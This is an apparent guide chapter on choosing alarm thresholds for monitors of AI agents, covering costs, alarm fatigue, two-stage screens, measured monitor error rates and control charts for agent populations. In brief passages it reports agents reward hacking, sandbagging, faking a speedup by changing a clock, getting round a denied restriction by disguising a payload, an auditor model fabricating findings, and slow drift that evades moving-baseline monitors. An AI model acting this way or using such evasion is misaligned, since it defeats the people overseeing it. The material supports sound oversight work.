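One way to choose is to compare **costs**. Let C_false be the cost of an alarm on an acceptable run, C_miss the cost of leaving a harmful run without an alarm, and p the probability that a run with a given score is harmful. An alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and staying silent has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The alarm is therefore the cheaper choice when

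p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a review costs $10, a miss costs $20,000, and an alarm on a harmful run averts the whole cost of the miss, the operator should raise an alarm whenever the probability that a run is harmful exceeds 0.05%. Of the 902 runs that score between 65 and 80, 2 are harmful (0.22%), so runs in this range should trigger alarms. Of the roughly 9,000 runs that score between 50 and 65, 0.8 are harmful (0.009%), so these should not. Of the four thresholds, 65 costs the least.

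The probability must be calculated from runs near the threshold. The share of all alarms that are real is too high for this purpose because it includes high-scoring runs, which would raise alarms anyway. At a threshold of 50, that share is 0.098%, which is above 0.05% and would wrongly seem to justify the lower threshold.

The operator could instead start from its **alert budget**, the number of alarms its reviewers can properly examine in a day. If that number is 200, the lowest workable threshold in the table is 80. Keeping the threshold at 65 and reviewing a random 200 of the 1,009 alarms would find about 1.8 harmful runs a day, compared with 7 at a threshold of 80. Reviewing the highest-scoring alarms first would avoid most of that loss.

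A regulator or safety team might instead require a **minimum detection rate**, such as 95%. Only the threshold of 50 meets it, and that threshold raises about 10,010 alarms a day. The reviewers could read 2% of them, so the monitor would meet the requirement while most of the harmful runs it flagged went unread.

With the same numbers, the alert budget gives a threshold of 80, the costs give 65 and the detection requirement gives 50. Lowering the threshold from 80 to 65 would require 900 more reviews a day, which cost $9,000, and would prevent two misses worth $40,000. An operator that trusts its cost figures should therefore hire more reviewers. Until it does, 80 is the better threshold, because its current reviewers couldn't read the additional alarms.

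A minimum detection rate is also difficult to verify. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor detects at least 95% of harmful runs, the operator would have to test it on 59 independent harmful runs without a single miss. The requirement also needs a limit on false alarms, since a monitor that flags every run has perfect detection. Rosu and Wang (2026) met a version of this problem in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, when they trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden misbehaviour. Under their early reward schemes, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to report conclusions it had not established. After changing the scheme, they still had to include targets with no hidden misbehaviour to keep false positives low.

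### Putting a price on a missed incident

The cost rule needs only a rough value for C_miss. At $10 per review, lowering the threshold from 80 to 65 costs $9,000 a day and catches two more harmful runs, so it is worthwhile if a miss costs more than $4,500. Lowering it again to 50 costs another $90,000 a day and catches 0.8 more, so it is worthwhile only if a miss costs more than $112,500. A threshold of 65 is therefore the best of the three for any estimate between $4,500 and $112,500. By the same calculation, an operator that could afford more reviewers but keeps its threshold at 80 is acting as if a missed incident costs less than $4,500.

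For rare, severe harm, even a range that wide may be too narrow. Suppose most missed incidents cost $1,000, but a few would expose every customer's records and cost $1 billion. If one harmful run in 5,000 is that severe, the average miss costs about $201,000 and the operator should use a threshold of 50. If one in a million is, the average is about $2,000 and the threshold should be 80. The operator has 3,650 harmful runs a year, so even at the higher rate it has a 48% chance of a year without such a case. A year without one would therefore barely help it tell the two rates apart.

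Much of the damage may also fall on customers or strangers and never appear in the operator's accounts. The other side of the inequality, the probability of harm, is uncertain too. Estimating it from a score requires harmful examples, and there may be none for the most severe harms. A precise threshold calculated from the inequality would be mostly guesswork for those harms.

It seems better to treat severe harm separately. The operator has seen thousands of wrongly issued refunds and can use costs to set the threshold for them. For leaks of customer data, it can require a minimum detection rate and test it with planted cases. If leaks have their own score, the operator can set a lower threshold for them without adding alarms about refunds. This only works if the score distinguishes leaks from wrongly issued refunds and reviewers can handle both sets of alarms.

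### Alarm fatigue

Reviewers dismiss some of a monitor's real alarms. If the monitor detects a share d of harmful runs and reviewers recognise a share r of those, the overall miss rate is 1 − dr. Because of alarm fatigue, r falls as reviewers see more false alarms, so the overall miss rate also depends on the false positive rate.

A lower threshold can lead to more missed incidents if reviewers recognise fewer real alarms as the volume grows. Suppose they recognise 95% of real alarms at a threshold of 80, which produces about 100 alarms a day, but 60% at a threshold of 65, which produces about 1,000. They would find 6.65 harmful runs a day at 80 and 5.4 at 65, even though the monitor flags more harmful runs at 65. The lower threshold would be better only if reviewers still recognised more than 74% of real alarms at the higher volume.

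Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how often users reject a dangerous command when most approval prompts are false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user to approve each command before it runs, and nearly all of these prompts concern safe commands. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, one prompt partway through each session showed a clearly dangerous command instead. Testers rejected only 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

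The decline fits alarm fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have already been in the habit of approving prompts, or taken little care because the test project wasn't their own. Anthropic was also arguing that its classifier should replace these prompts. The experiment varied how many prompts people had already seen, so it doesn't show how the share of false alarms affects attention.

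A human check can add little when the reviewer is tired. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, so requiring both the classifier and the tester to approve each command would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Medical researchers have studied the problem for longer. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, analysed about 1.27 million software reminders shown to 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The total number of visits made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. But in an earlier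 study that the paper cites, the response rate to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, so it remains unclear whether people gradually stop noticing a particular alarm.

These are correlations, and a clinician who dismisses a reminder may be right to do so, which means the miss rate can't be inferred from the acceptance rate. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* is even less direct evidence about misses, because it surveyed how fatigued nurses felt. The mean fatigue score was 27.6 where fewer than 30% of alarms required no action, and 35.4 where more than 70% required no action.

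The direction of the effect is fairly clear, but none of these studies gives a curve that an operator could use to set a threshold. Axelsson judged from research on plant control rooms that most people working with an alarm would stop trusting it well before half of its alerts were false. Monitors of rare harm in AI agents will usually have a far higher share of false alerts. An operator can estimate r for its own reviewers by comparing how many planted harmful runs they catch on busy and quiet days. The operator can also merge repeated alarms. If 90 agents waive the same fee on one day, a single alarm that lists all 90 cases is easier to take seriously than 90 separate ones.

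### Different responses at different thresholds

Under the cost rule, each response, from a log entry to a pause, has its own threshold. To compare a stronger response with a weaker one, the operator needs to know how much more loss the stronger one causes on an acceptable run and how much more harm it prevents on a harmful run.

Suppose a harmful run does $20,000 of damage in the few minutes before anyone can respond, another $20,000 overnight and another $20,000 after that. A review the next morning costs $10 and prevents only the last part. Paging someone, which means calling a person to act at once, costs $190 more and also prevents the overnight damage. Pausing the agent automatically costs a further $5,000 in interrupted work and prevents the damage of the first minutes too. A review is then worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds 0.05%, a page when it exceeds about 0.9%, and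 a pause when it exceeds 20%. The same four thresholds as before would sort a day's alarms like this:

| Score | Harmful runs | Acceptable runs | Share harmful | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 95 | 4 | 10 | 29% | Pause |
| 80 to 95 | 3 | 90 | 3.2% | Page |
| 65 to 80 | 2 | 900 | 0.22% | Review |
| 50 to 65 | 0.8 | 9,000 | 0.009% | Log |

The pauses and pages would use 107 of the 200 alerts in the budget. Reviewers could use the other 93 for the highest-scoring runs in the review tier. They could also occasionally check a random sample of the log for kinds of harm that the score underrates.

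Hospitals have tried tiered alerts to reduce alarm fatigue. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of the medical evidence, found that single-site studies had shown the approach to be feasible. Feasibility does not establish that tiered alerts reduce missed incidents.

Whether a response is worth the risk of a false alarm depends on how that response works. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers who build on its models, describes a monitor that can either send an alert or block the rest of a conversation, depending on how the developer's software connects to the model. Developers generally cannot resume a blocked conversation, so a false alarm can leave a task unfinished. The monitor also works after the fact, so an agent may complete a harmful action before the block takes effect. For both reasons,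 blocking makes sense only at a higher probability of harm. OpenAI tells developers to treat a flag as a reason to review what the agent did, not as proof that it disobeyed.

The response to an alarm in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is much less disruptive. In auto mode, a classifier checks potentially dangerous actions before they run. If it blocks one, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The system stops the agent and asks the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of acceptable actions. If errors were independent, a session with 200 checked actions would have a 55% chance of at least one wrong block, so ending the session each time would make long tasks impractical. Under the same assumption, three wrong blocks in a row would happen about once in 16 million sets of three actions. They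 will be more common in practice, because after wrongly blocking one action, the classifier is likely to block similar ones the agent tries next.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma in network security. When attackers are rare, most alarms are false, so responding to every alarm is expensive, but a detector is useless if everyone ignores it. One way to avoid this dilemma is to act on accumulated alarms.

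### A cheap screen before a costly one

An operator can also reduce false alarms by rechecking suspicious runs with a better, more expensive monitor, so that a run reaches a person only if both monitors flag it. If the first monitor has a detection rate of d₁ and a false positive rate of f₁, and the second flags shares d₂ and f₂ of the harmful and acceptable runs *that the first flagged*, the combined detection rate is d₁d₂ and the combined false positive rate is f₁f₂.

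Suppose the cheap screen detects 95% of harmful runs with a false positive rate of 2%. Of the operator's million daily runs, it sends 9.5 harmful ones and about 20,000 acceptable ones to the costly screen. The costly screen then flags 90% of those harmful runs and 0.5% of the acceptable ones, or 8.55 harmful runs and 100 acceptable ones. Together, the screens detect 85.5% of harmful runs at a false positive rate of 0.01%, compared with 70% for the single monitor at the same rate. If the screens cost 0.1 cents and 5 cents per run, using both costs about $2,000 a day, while running the costly one on everything would cost $50,000.

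The expensive second screen's error rates must come from runs that the cheap first screen flagged, because those are the acceptable runs that look most like harmful ones. A screen that wrongly flags 0.5% of ordinary runs might wrongly flag 5% of these, and reviewers would then get 1,000 false alarms instead of 100. The second screen also can't catch harmful runs that the first one missed, so the first should have a low threshold and the second should remove most of the false alarms.

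Anthropic built auto mode in this way. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to lean towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model examines the same action again and reasons about it before deciding. Anthropic measured the false positive rate on 10,000 actions from its employees' sessions, and the miss rates on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data:

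| | False positive rate | Miss rate, real unauthorised actions | Miss rate, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

These figures imply that the reasoning stage kept the flag on about 5% of the acceptable actions the filter had flagged and about 89% of the unauthorised ones. False alarms fell by a factor of about 21, while misses rose by a factor of about 2.6. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much harm a miss does compared with a false alarm, and Anthropic advises against relying on auto mode in place of careful human review where the stakes are high. The 17% miss rate is also imprecise because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

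In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" a proposed code change as consent to overwrite the project's history. More reasoning gives a model more opportunity to find an innocent explanation, so it raises fewer false alarms but also misses some real incidents.

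### Error rates measured on real agents

In October 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published MALT, a dataset of 10,919 records of agents at work. Some contain reward hacking, and others contain sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. METR tested language models as monitors on the 2,690 records that people had checked, including 1,014 acceptable ones. At a false positive rate of 5%, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

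METR chose a 5% false positive rate because its researchers could handle about that many false alarms during an evaluation. The rate was in effect an alert budget, and it would be far too high in deployment. On the operator's million daily runs, it would produce 50,000 false alarms a day alongside 8 or 9 true ones. If each alarm took five minutes to review, the operator would need about 520 people working eight-hour days. The customer-service company, with 50,000 runs a day, would get about 2,500 false alarms against a budget of 600, and the number would grow with every agent it added.

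The results also don't show how these monitors would perform at a false positive rate of 0.01%. Even if none of the 1,014 acceptable runs triggered an alarm, they could only establish with 95% confidence that the rate was below about 0.3%. Confirming 0.01% would take about 30,000 acceptable runs without a single alarm. The best monitor's area under the ROC curve for reward hacking was 0.96, but false positive rates below 0.01% make up only a ten-thousandth of the curve's width, so they barely affect that figure. METR also found that its monitors seldom gave scores between 0 and 10, the ends of their scale, which leaves few distinct thresholds to choose from.

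The detection rates may be optimistic as well. Most of those cases came from models that had to be told to sandbag, and METR warns that the results are often more obvious than real sandbagging would be. The monitors also missed some blatant cheating. One agent that was supposed to speed up a program changed the clock so that the program appeared to run 1,000 times faster, and the monitor gave the run a score of 0.

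Long records of tool use seem especially hard to judge. *RH-Detect* (2026) tested language models on several collections of reward hacking and found that the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and another collection of long agent records than on the other sources. Two of the models were more than 93% accurate overall at a shared threshold. That is little evidence that they would catch rare harm, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99.999% accurate on the operator's million runs. The shared threshold also suited some models better than others. One model gave substantial suspicion scores to acceptable answers, so an operator that replaces the model inside its monitor should compute a new threshold.

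Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, repeated METR's tests with newer models. At a 5% false positive rate, the best now caught nearly all the reward hacking, but still only about 80% of the sandbagging. False alarms rose as the researchers tried to catch more real cases. They concluded that the models they tested were very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but were not a feasible way to catch nearly every instance of it.

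The base rate of harmful runs can be estimated without knowing which alarms are real. If a monitor has detection rate d and false positive rate f, and a share a of all runs raise an alarm, the base rate is (a − f)/(d − f). With a detection rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, alarms on 6.5% of runs imply that 2% of runs are harmful, even though three-quarters of the alarms are false. This method fails when harm is very rare. If 10 runs in a million are harmful, they raise the share of alarms from 5% to only 5.00075%, and nobody knows a monitor's false positive rate that precisely.

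Spending more on computing can replace some human reading. Hall and Thompson report that METR spent roughly $400,000 on model use to investigate a 2026 incident in which a swarm of agents left about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments. METR's investigators warned that one of the models they used often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. If a monitor and the model that reviews its alarms share such a weakness, they will tend to miss the same cases.

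OpenAI's monitor of its internal coding agents operates at a very different point on the curve from METR's 5%. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a language model reads each interaction after it ends, including the agent's reasoning, and assigns a category and a severity. People then review the suspicious interactions. In five months, the monitor covered tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations raised alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest severity.

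That is six or seven moderate alerts a day, which a small team can investigate properly. If there were at least 20 million conversations and each counts as one trajectory, at most about one trajectory in 20,000 raised a moderate alert, so the false positive rate at that severity is at most about 0.005%. A rate of 5% would have produced a million false alarms over the same period.

The alerts have been useful. In one case, an agent that had been denied access tried to get around the restriction by disguising suspicious content and building a payload in small steps, none obviously harmful on its own. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made similar incidents less frequent but did not end them.

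OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure what share of incidents the monitor misses in real traffic. Tarre reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but employees mostly report what they happen to notice, and both they and the monitor may miss subtle misconduct. The strength of this evidence also depends on the number of reports. Catching ten out of ten, for example, would still be compatible with a miss rate of up to 26%. The monitor also scored perfectly in a test where agents tried to sabotage code, but OpenAI considers that test easier than real deployments in several respects. A low number of alerts shows that reviewers can keep up, but it could also mean that the threshold is too high.

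## Raising alarms over time with fixed and moving baselines

A monitor of individual runs scores each run once, whereas a population monitor recalculates its score at regular intervals and compares it with a limit each time. The customer-service company, for example, might check each day what share of its 1,000 agents waived a fee. It needs to know how often these checks will raise false alarms over a year, and how long they would take to detect a real change. Both depend on whether the company compares the score with a *fixed baseline*, which is reference data from one past period, or a *moving baseline*, which it re-estimates continually from recent behaviour.

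### How repeated checks add up

The chance of at least one false alarm grows with repeated checks, just as it does with the tool calls within a run. If each of t independent checks has a false alarm probability of α, that chance is 1 − (1 − α)ᵗ. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a guide to a software library for evaluating AI systems, uses this formula to show that a monitor that runs long enough will almost certainly raise a false alarm.

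A common choice is to set alarm limits three standard deviations above and below the mean. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 0.27% of checks raise a false alarm, or about one in 370. A company that checks once a day has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. One that checks every hour has an 86% chance within a month. If a company checked 20 independent measures daily, it would have false alarms on about one day in 19.

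*Who Drifted* (2026), a study of how to monitor the scores that language models give in evaluations, measured what happens when a monitor doesn't correct for repeated testing. The monitor ran a test with a nominal error rate of 5% after every new observation. On data with no drift, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the streams from one dataset and 67% of those from another. In streams with a real change, it often seemed to detect the change quickly, but 16 of 60 alarms on the first dataset and 10 of 60 on the second came before the change.

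Default thresholds can also fail because they aren't adjusted for sample size. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census records with no drift. A widely used index of change, with its usual limit of 0.2, raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day's sample had 50 records, but on an average of only 1.6 days when each sample had 200. The index compares the share of records in each of ten bins with the share in the reference data. With 50 records, chance alone produces an index of around 0.18 for each of the 14 measures, so at least one will nearly always exceed the limit.

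One remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals around the running estimate. With a chosen probability, every interval in the series contains the true value, however often someone checks. GLIDE raises an alarm only when the whole interval lies above the limit, which keeps the chance of any false alarm over the monitor's lifetime within a set level, such as 5%. Each interval is wider than one designed for a single check, so the alarm comes later when something does change.

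### Average run length and detection delay

The *average run length* is the expected number of checks before the first alarm when nothing has changed. For independent checks with a false alarm probability of 0.27%, it is 1/0.0027, or about 370. The *detection delay* is the number of checks between a real change and the alarm. Raising a limit lengthens both, so the average run length and the detection delay trade off for repeated checks as the false positive rate and the miss rate do for single cases.

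*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes the average run length as the "lifespan" of a monitor until someone has to reset it. This description is useful, but the lifespan is only an average. If the average is 370 checks, half of all monitors would raise their first false alarm within 256 checks, and 8% within 30. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) points out that a requirement on the average alone allows false alarms to cluster at the start. In an extreme case, a monitor that raises an alarm at the first check half the time and at the 739th check the other half has an average run length of 370.

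A company can avoid this by also limiting the chance of a false alarm within a stated period. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) lists three common requirements: a minimum average run length, a maximum chance of a false alarm by a set date, and a maximum chance of one over the whole stream. The second probably suits most companies. An alarm that pauses every agent might be limited to a 1% chance of a false alarm each year, while one that only adds a case to a reviewer's queue could be allowed a false alarm once a month.

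### The Shewhart chart and the CUSUM

A Shewhart chart raises an alarm at any check where the value is more than k standard deviations above or below the mean. Usually k = 3, so the alarm is raised when the z-score, or standardised score, y is above 3 or below −3. The chart tests each score separately, so ten scores in a row at y = 2 raise no alarm, although such a sequence would be extremely unlikely by chance.

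The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up such evidence. The sum C starts at 0, and at each check t the monitor computes

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k),

raising an alarm when Cₜ exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is usually half the size of the shift that the monitor should catch quickly, in standard deviations. Subtracting it makes the sum tend to fall back when nothing has changed, and the floor at 0 stops a quiet period from building up credit against later evidence. A second sum with the signs reversed can detect a lasting fall.

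The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* works through a run of 15 values. The first seven come from a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and from the eighth onwards the mean is higher by about 1.3 standard deviations. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the checks around the change go like this:

| Check | Value | Standardised score y | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
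| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 (mean has risen) | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 (alarm) |

At check 8, for instance, the monitor adds 1.95 to the previous 0.14 and subtracts 0.5. The CUSUM passes 5 at check 12, the fifth check after the change. The Shewhart chart raises no alarm in the 15 checks. The highest y is 2.14, at check 4, before the change.

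The same chapter gives the average number of checks to an alarm for both charts, watching for rises and falls:

| Lasting shift, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects small shifts about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, but is slightly slower for very large ones. It was also faster for gradual change in a simple simulation in *GeomHerd* (2026), where the score rose steadily after a certain point. With both charts set to the same false alarm rate, the median delay was 28 steps for the CUSUM and 49 for the Shewhart chart. Many operators run both charts, which covers large and small shifts but adds their false alarms together. With the settings above, the combined charts could give a false alarm about every 206 checks.

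These figures assume that the company knows the true mean and standard deviation. If it underestimates the standard deviation by 10%, limits set at three estimated standard deviations are only 2.7 true standard deviations from the mean, and the average run length of the Shewhart chart falls from 370 to 144. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a correction that resamples the reference data to find how wide the limits must be for the run length to reach its target with 90% confidence. In an example with 100 reference values, the correction widened the limits of a related chart from 2.94 to 3.38 standard deviations.

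*KAISEN* (2026), a benchmark for auditing medical risk models, shows how much the right threshold can vary between populations. It tested a CUSUM on three simulated patient cohorts. At a single threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one cohort, while seven of the eight missed changes came from another. The benchmark therefore recommends fixing a target run length in advance, calibrating the threshold on the population that the monitor will cover, and recalibrating when that population changes. It offers no default threshold.

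A wrong mean is more damaging to a CUSUM than to a Shewhart chart, because the error accumulates. Suppose the company's agents learn a better way to handle complaints and their score settles half a standard deviation higher. By the table above, a CUSUM with the old baseline would raise an alarm about every 38 checks instead of every 465, and none of those alarms would indicate harmful behaviour. An obvious response is to update the baseline as the agents' scores change.

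### One trajectory for a population that learns

Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, studied this choice for agents that learn from each other. They first needed to reduce the behaviour of a whole population to a score that a chart can track, which they did in four steps:

1. At each point in time, the monitor puts the same set of questions to every agent. An embedding model converts each reply into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar meanings get similar numbers, and the monitor averages these over repeated replies to the same question.
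2. It measures how far apart the replies are for every pair of agents and times, including the same agent at two different times.
3. It places every agent at every time as a point on a map, so that distances on the map match these differences as closely as possible. The population at one time is then a cloud of points.
4. It measures how much the clouds at different times differ and makes a second map, with one point for each time. In the experiments this second map has one dimension, so the population has one number at each time.

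The sequence of these numbers is the population's trajectory. The monitor applies a Shewhart chart to it, with limits at the baseline mean plus or minus k standard deviations. The trajectory shows that the population has changed, but not which agent is responsible or whether the change is harmful.

The main simulation had five agents, all using GPT-4o-mini, and 50 questions. Forty questions had permanent answers, and the answers to the other ten changed with a probability of 4% at each step. Each agent began with its own share of the answers in a database and could learn the rest only by asking other agents, five questions at a time. Agents that prioritised recent information kept up fairly well with the changing answers. Agents that kept the first answer they learned fell to about 20% accuracy on those questions, no better than chance, so a healthy population had to keep changing its behaviour.

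With a fixed baseline from steps 100 to 300, the trajectory drifted below the baseline mean and repeatedly crossed the lower limit, although every agent was working as intended. With a moving baseline of the latest 200 steps, the limits followed the trajectory, which mostly stayed within them. Helm and colleagues conclude that a population like this needs a moving baseline to keep false alarms at a reasonable level.

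The evidence for that is a chart of one simulated population, without false alarm rates for the two baselines. The method also built its maps from all time points together, so the position of step 300 depended partly on what the agents did later. A live monitor can't use later data, so it would have to fix the map using an early reference period. Helm and colleagues note that anyone who could influence the agents during that period could distort the map used to monitor them afterwards.

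They then made one of the five agents give a planted answer instead of correct ones. When the agent changed abruptly, the chart raised several alarms in a row. When it changed gradually, the limits moved with the trajectory and the chart raised few alarms, while the other agents' accuracy slowly declined and stayed lower.

Larger simulations replaced the language model with a simple rule for looking up answers. In one network of 100,000 agents, 100 compromised agents spread a planted answer to 57% of the others, but the chart raised no more alarms than in the same network without compromised agents. With a smaller pool of questions, a single compromised agent spread its answer to every other agent, and in networks of 1,000 or more the alarm rate rose to between 1.4 and 1.8 times its normal level. Reviewers who expected occasional false alarms might still have missed the increase.

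### How a moving baseline absorbs a lasting change

Suppose the score's mean rises suddenly and stays up, and the baseline is a window of the latest w scores. At first the window contains only old values, so the new ones stand out. As new values enter, the baseline mean rises towards them. After w checks the window contains only new values, so comparing each score only with recent ones no longer reveals the shift. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* states in its detection-window lemma that the chance of an alarm from then on equals the ordinary false alarm rate, whatever the size of the shift.

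The lemma gives the longest time that a shift can remain visible, but a Shewhart chart usually stops detecting it much sooner. While the window contains both old and new values, its standard deviation is larger, which widens the limits. If a shift of size δ is so large that ordinary variation hardly matters, and a share f of the window consists of new values, the window's mean has risen by about fδ and its standard deviation is about δ√(f(1 − f)). The next value is therefore about √((1 − f)/f) standard deviations above the mean, regardless of δ. This exceeds 3 only while f is below about one tenth.

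With a window of 200 checks, even an enormous shift would set off alarms for only about the first 20 checks. Helm and colleagues argue in their appendix that a large enough shift can be detected at a rate better than chance for the whole window, but they treat the standard deviation as almost unchanged. Their lemma does not depend on that assumption. Reviewers who see a burst of alarms followed by silence should not assume that the agents have returned to normal.

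A CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same weakness. It can catch some changes that a Shewhart chart misses, because its sum includes evidence from when the shift was entering the window. But once the window contains only data from after the shift, the standardised scores return to their usual distribution and the sum stops growing. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline avoids this, but it also accumulates every legitimate change.

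A longer window for the moving baseline keeps a shift visible for longer but takes longer to adapt when the agents learn something useful. A shorter window adapts quickly but gives poor estimates of the mean and standard deviation. Limits set at three estimated standard deviations produce false alarms on about 0.3% of checks with a window of 200 and about 0.6% with a window of 30, according to a formula in Helm and colleagues' appendix.

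With a moving baseline, gradual change is harder to detect than a sudden shift because the latest score never differs much from those in the window. Each small change becomes part of the baseline for the next one, so the total change can grow large without any single comparison looking unusual.

### What the learning-security trade-off proves

Helm and colleagues prove a theorem about such gradual change. For any displacement of the population below a certain ceiling, and given enough compromised agents, there is some change slow enough to produce that displacement while keeping the chance of an alarm at each check as close as desired to the ordinary false alarm rate. The proof rests on five assumptions:

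- When nothing is wrong, the scores are independent and all come from one continuous distribution.
- Extreme scores are about as rare as in a normal distribution, or rarer.
- Up to a certain total amount of misbehaviour, the expected displacement of the population is proportional to the expected number of harmful replies.
- The displacement becomes more predictable as the number of compromised agents grows.
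- The less often compromised agents misbehave, the less the score changes at each step.

The detection-window lemma needs only the first of these assumptions and a shift that moves the whole distribution without changing its shape. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption fails in their own simulation, where the trajectory of healthy agents drifts. They expect the results to extend to scores with limited dependence over time. They state the last three assumptions as conditions and do not derive them from how agents behave, so it is unknown whether a real population meets them.

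The paper draws what it calls the learning-security trade-off from the theorem. A monitor should detect harmful drift without raising extra false alarms when agents adapt to real changes in their environment. The paper shows that a moving baseline fails to detect harmful drift, while a fixed baseline raises extra false alarms because any legitimate shift well beyond its limits will set off an alarm at nearly every check.

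The paper also says that each type of baseline meets the requirement that the other fails, but it proves only the failures, and the successes have exceptions. A moving baseline will raise alarms over a sudden legitimate change, such as a new model version, until its window contains enough data from after the change. A fixed baseline can miss harmful changes that stay well inside its limits.

The claim that no monitor can meet both requirements against every adversary is a conjecture. So is the more hopeful claim that for any way of evading a monitor, someone could design another that detects it. The first conjecture is plausible for monitors that measure only how far behaviour has moved, because useful learning and slow subversion can move it by the same amount in the same direction. It is less convincing for a monitor with other information, such as whether the refunds agents issued were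 valid. Helm and colleagues expect the trade-off to persist even when a monitor can read agents' reasoning and tool calls, but they call this an open question.

### A threshold that adjusts to its own alarms

Instead of moving the baseline, a monitor can keep the baseline and move the threshold. Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*, proposes this as part of a system for supervising populations of up to several hundred agents ("MAS" stands for multi-agent systems). Designers define norms, such as a fair division of a shared resource, and the monitor computes a score for each norm at every step. It then does the following:

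1. It adds the score's excess over its baseline mean, minus a small allowance, to a running sum that cannot fall below 0. This is an ordinary CUSUM.
2. If the sum exceeds the threshold h, it raises an alarm and resets the sum to 0.
3. It changes h by η × (a − α), where a is 1 after an alarm and 0 otherwise, α is the target alarm rate, and η is a step size that shrinks over time.

With a target of 5%, each alarm raises the threshold by 0.95η and each step without an alarm lowers it by 0.05η. The increases and decreases balance when the monitor raises an alarm on one step in 20. If nothing harmful is happening, all of these alarms are false, so the threshold gradually moves to a level that gives the intended false alarm rate. This is useful when the score's distribution is unknown in advance.

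This rule is flawed because it counts all alarms, true or false. Suppose the agents begin to violate a norm persistently, so that the sum grows by 1 at each step. With a threshold of 5, the monitor would raise an alarm every five or six steps. That is far more often than the target of one every 20 steps, so the threshold rises until it reaches about 20 and the alarms are again 20 steps apart. If the violations become twice as severe and the sum grows by 2 at each step, the threshold settles at about 40, with alarms still 20 steps apart. In the long run, the reviewers see the same number of alarms whether the agents are behaving well, badly or very badly. The higher threshold also delays the next detection. If the company fixes the first problem and another of the same size soon follows, the monitor will need about 20 steps to catch it, compared with five or six at the start.

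The same thing happens with any threshold that holds the number of alarms constant. At the customer-service company, a threshold of 70 produced 579 alarms in a day, 80 of them for the day's 100 harmful runs. Suppose harmful runs increase to 1,000 a day and the score distributions of harmful and acceptable runs stay the same. At 70, the monitor would now raise about 1,290 alarms, and the surge would be obvious. A rule that keeps the number at 579 would leave the reviewers' queue looking as busy as before, but it would raise the threshold to slightly above 85. The miss rate would rise from 20% to more than 45%, and the number of missed harmful runs from 20 a day to more than 450. With 5,000 harmful runs a day, 579 alarms could cover at most 12% of them.

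Such a rule keeps the alarms within the alert budget, but the company should also track the threshold and the number of runs that would have exceeded the old threshold. In this example, the company would see the problem immediately from either figure.

Alqithami proves that the long-run false alarm rate reaches its target, but the theorem assumes that no harmful drift occurs, which is the case where counting every alarm does no damage. The analysis also assumes that changes in the agents' behaviour keep shrinking, which would not hold for a company that retrains its agents every few months. The formula in the theoretical section has the opposite sign from the one in the algorithm. Taken literally, the theoretical version would raise the threshold at nearly every quiet step until the monitor raised no alarms. This is probably a slip, but anyone who implements the method should use the algorithm's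 version.

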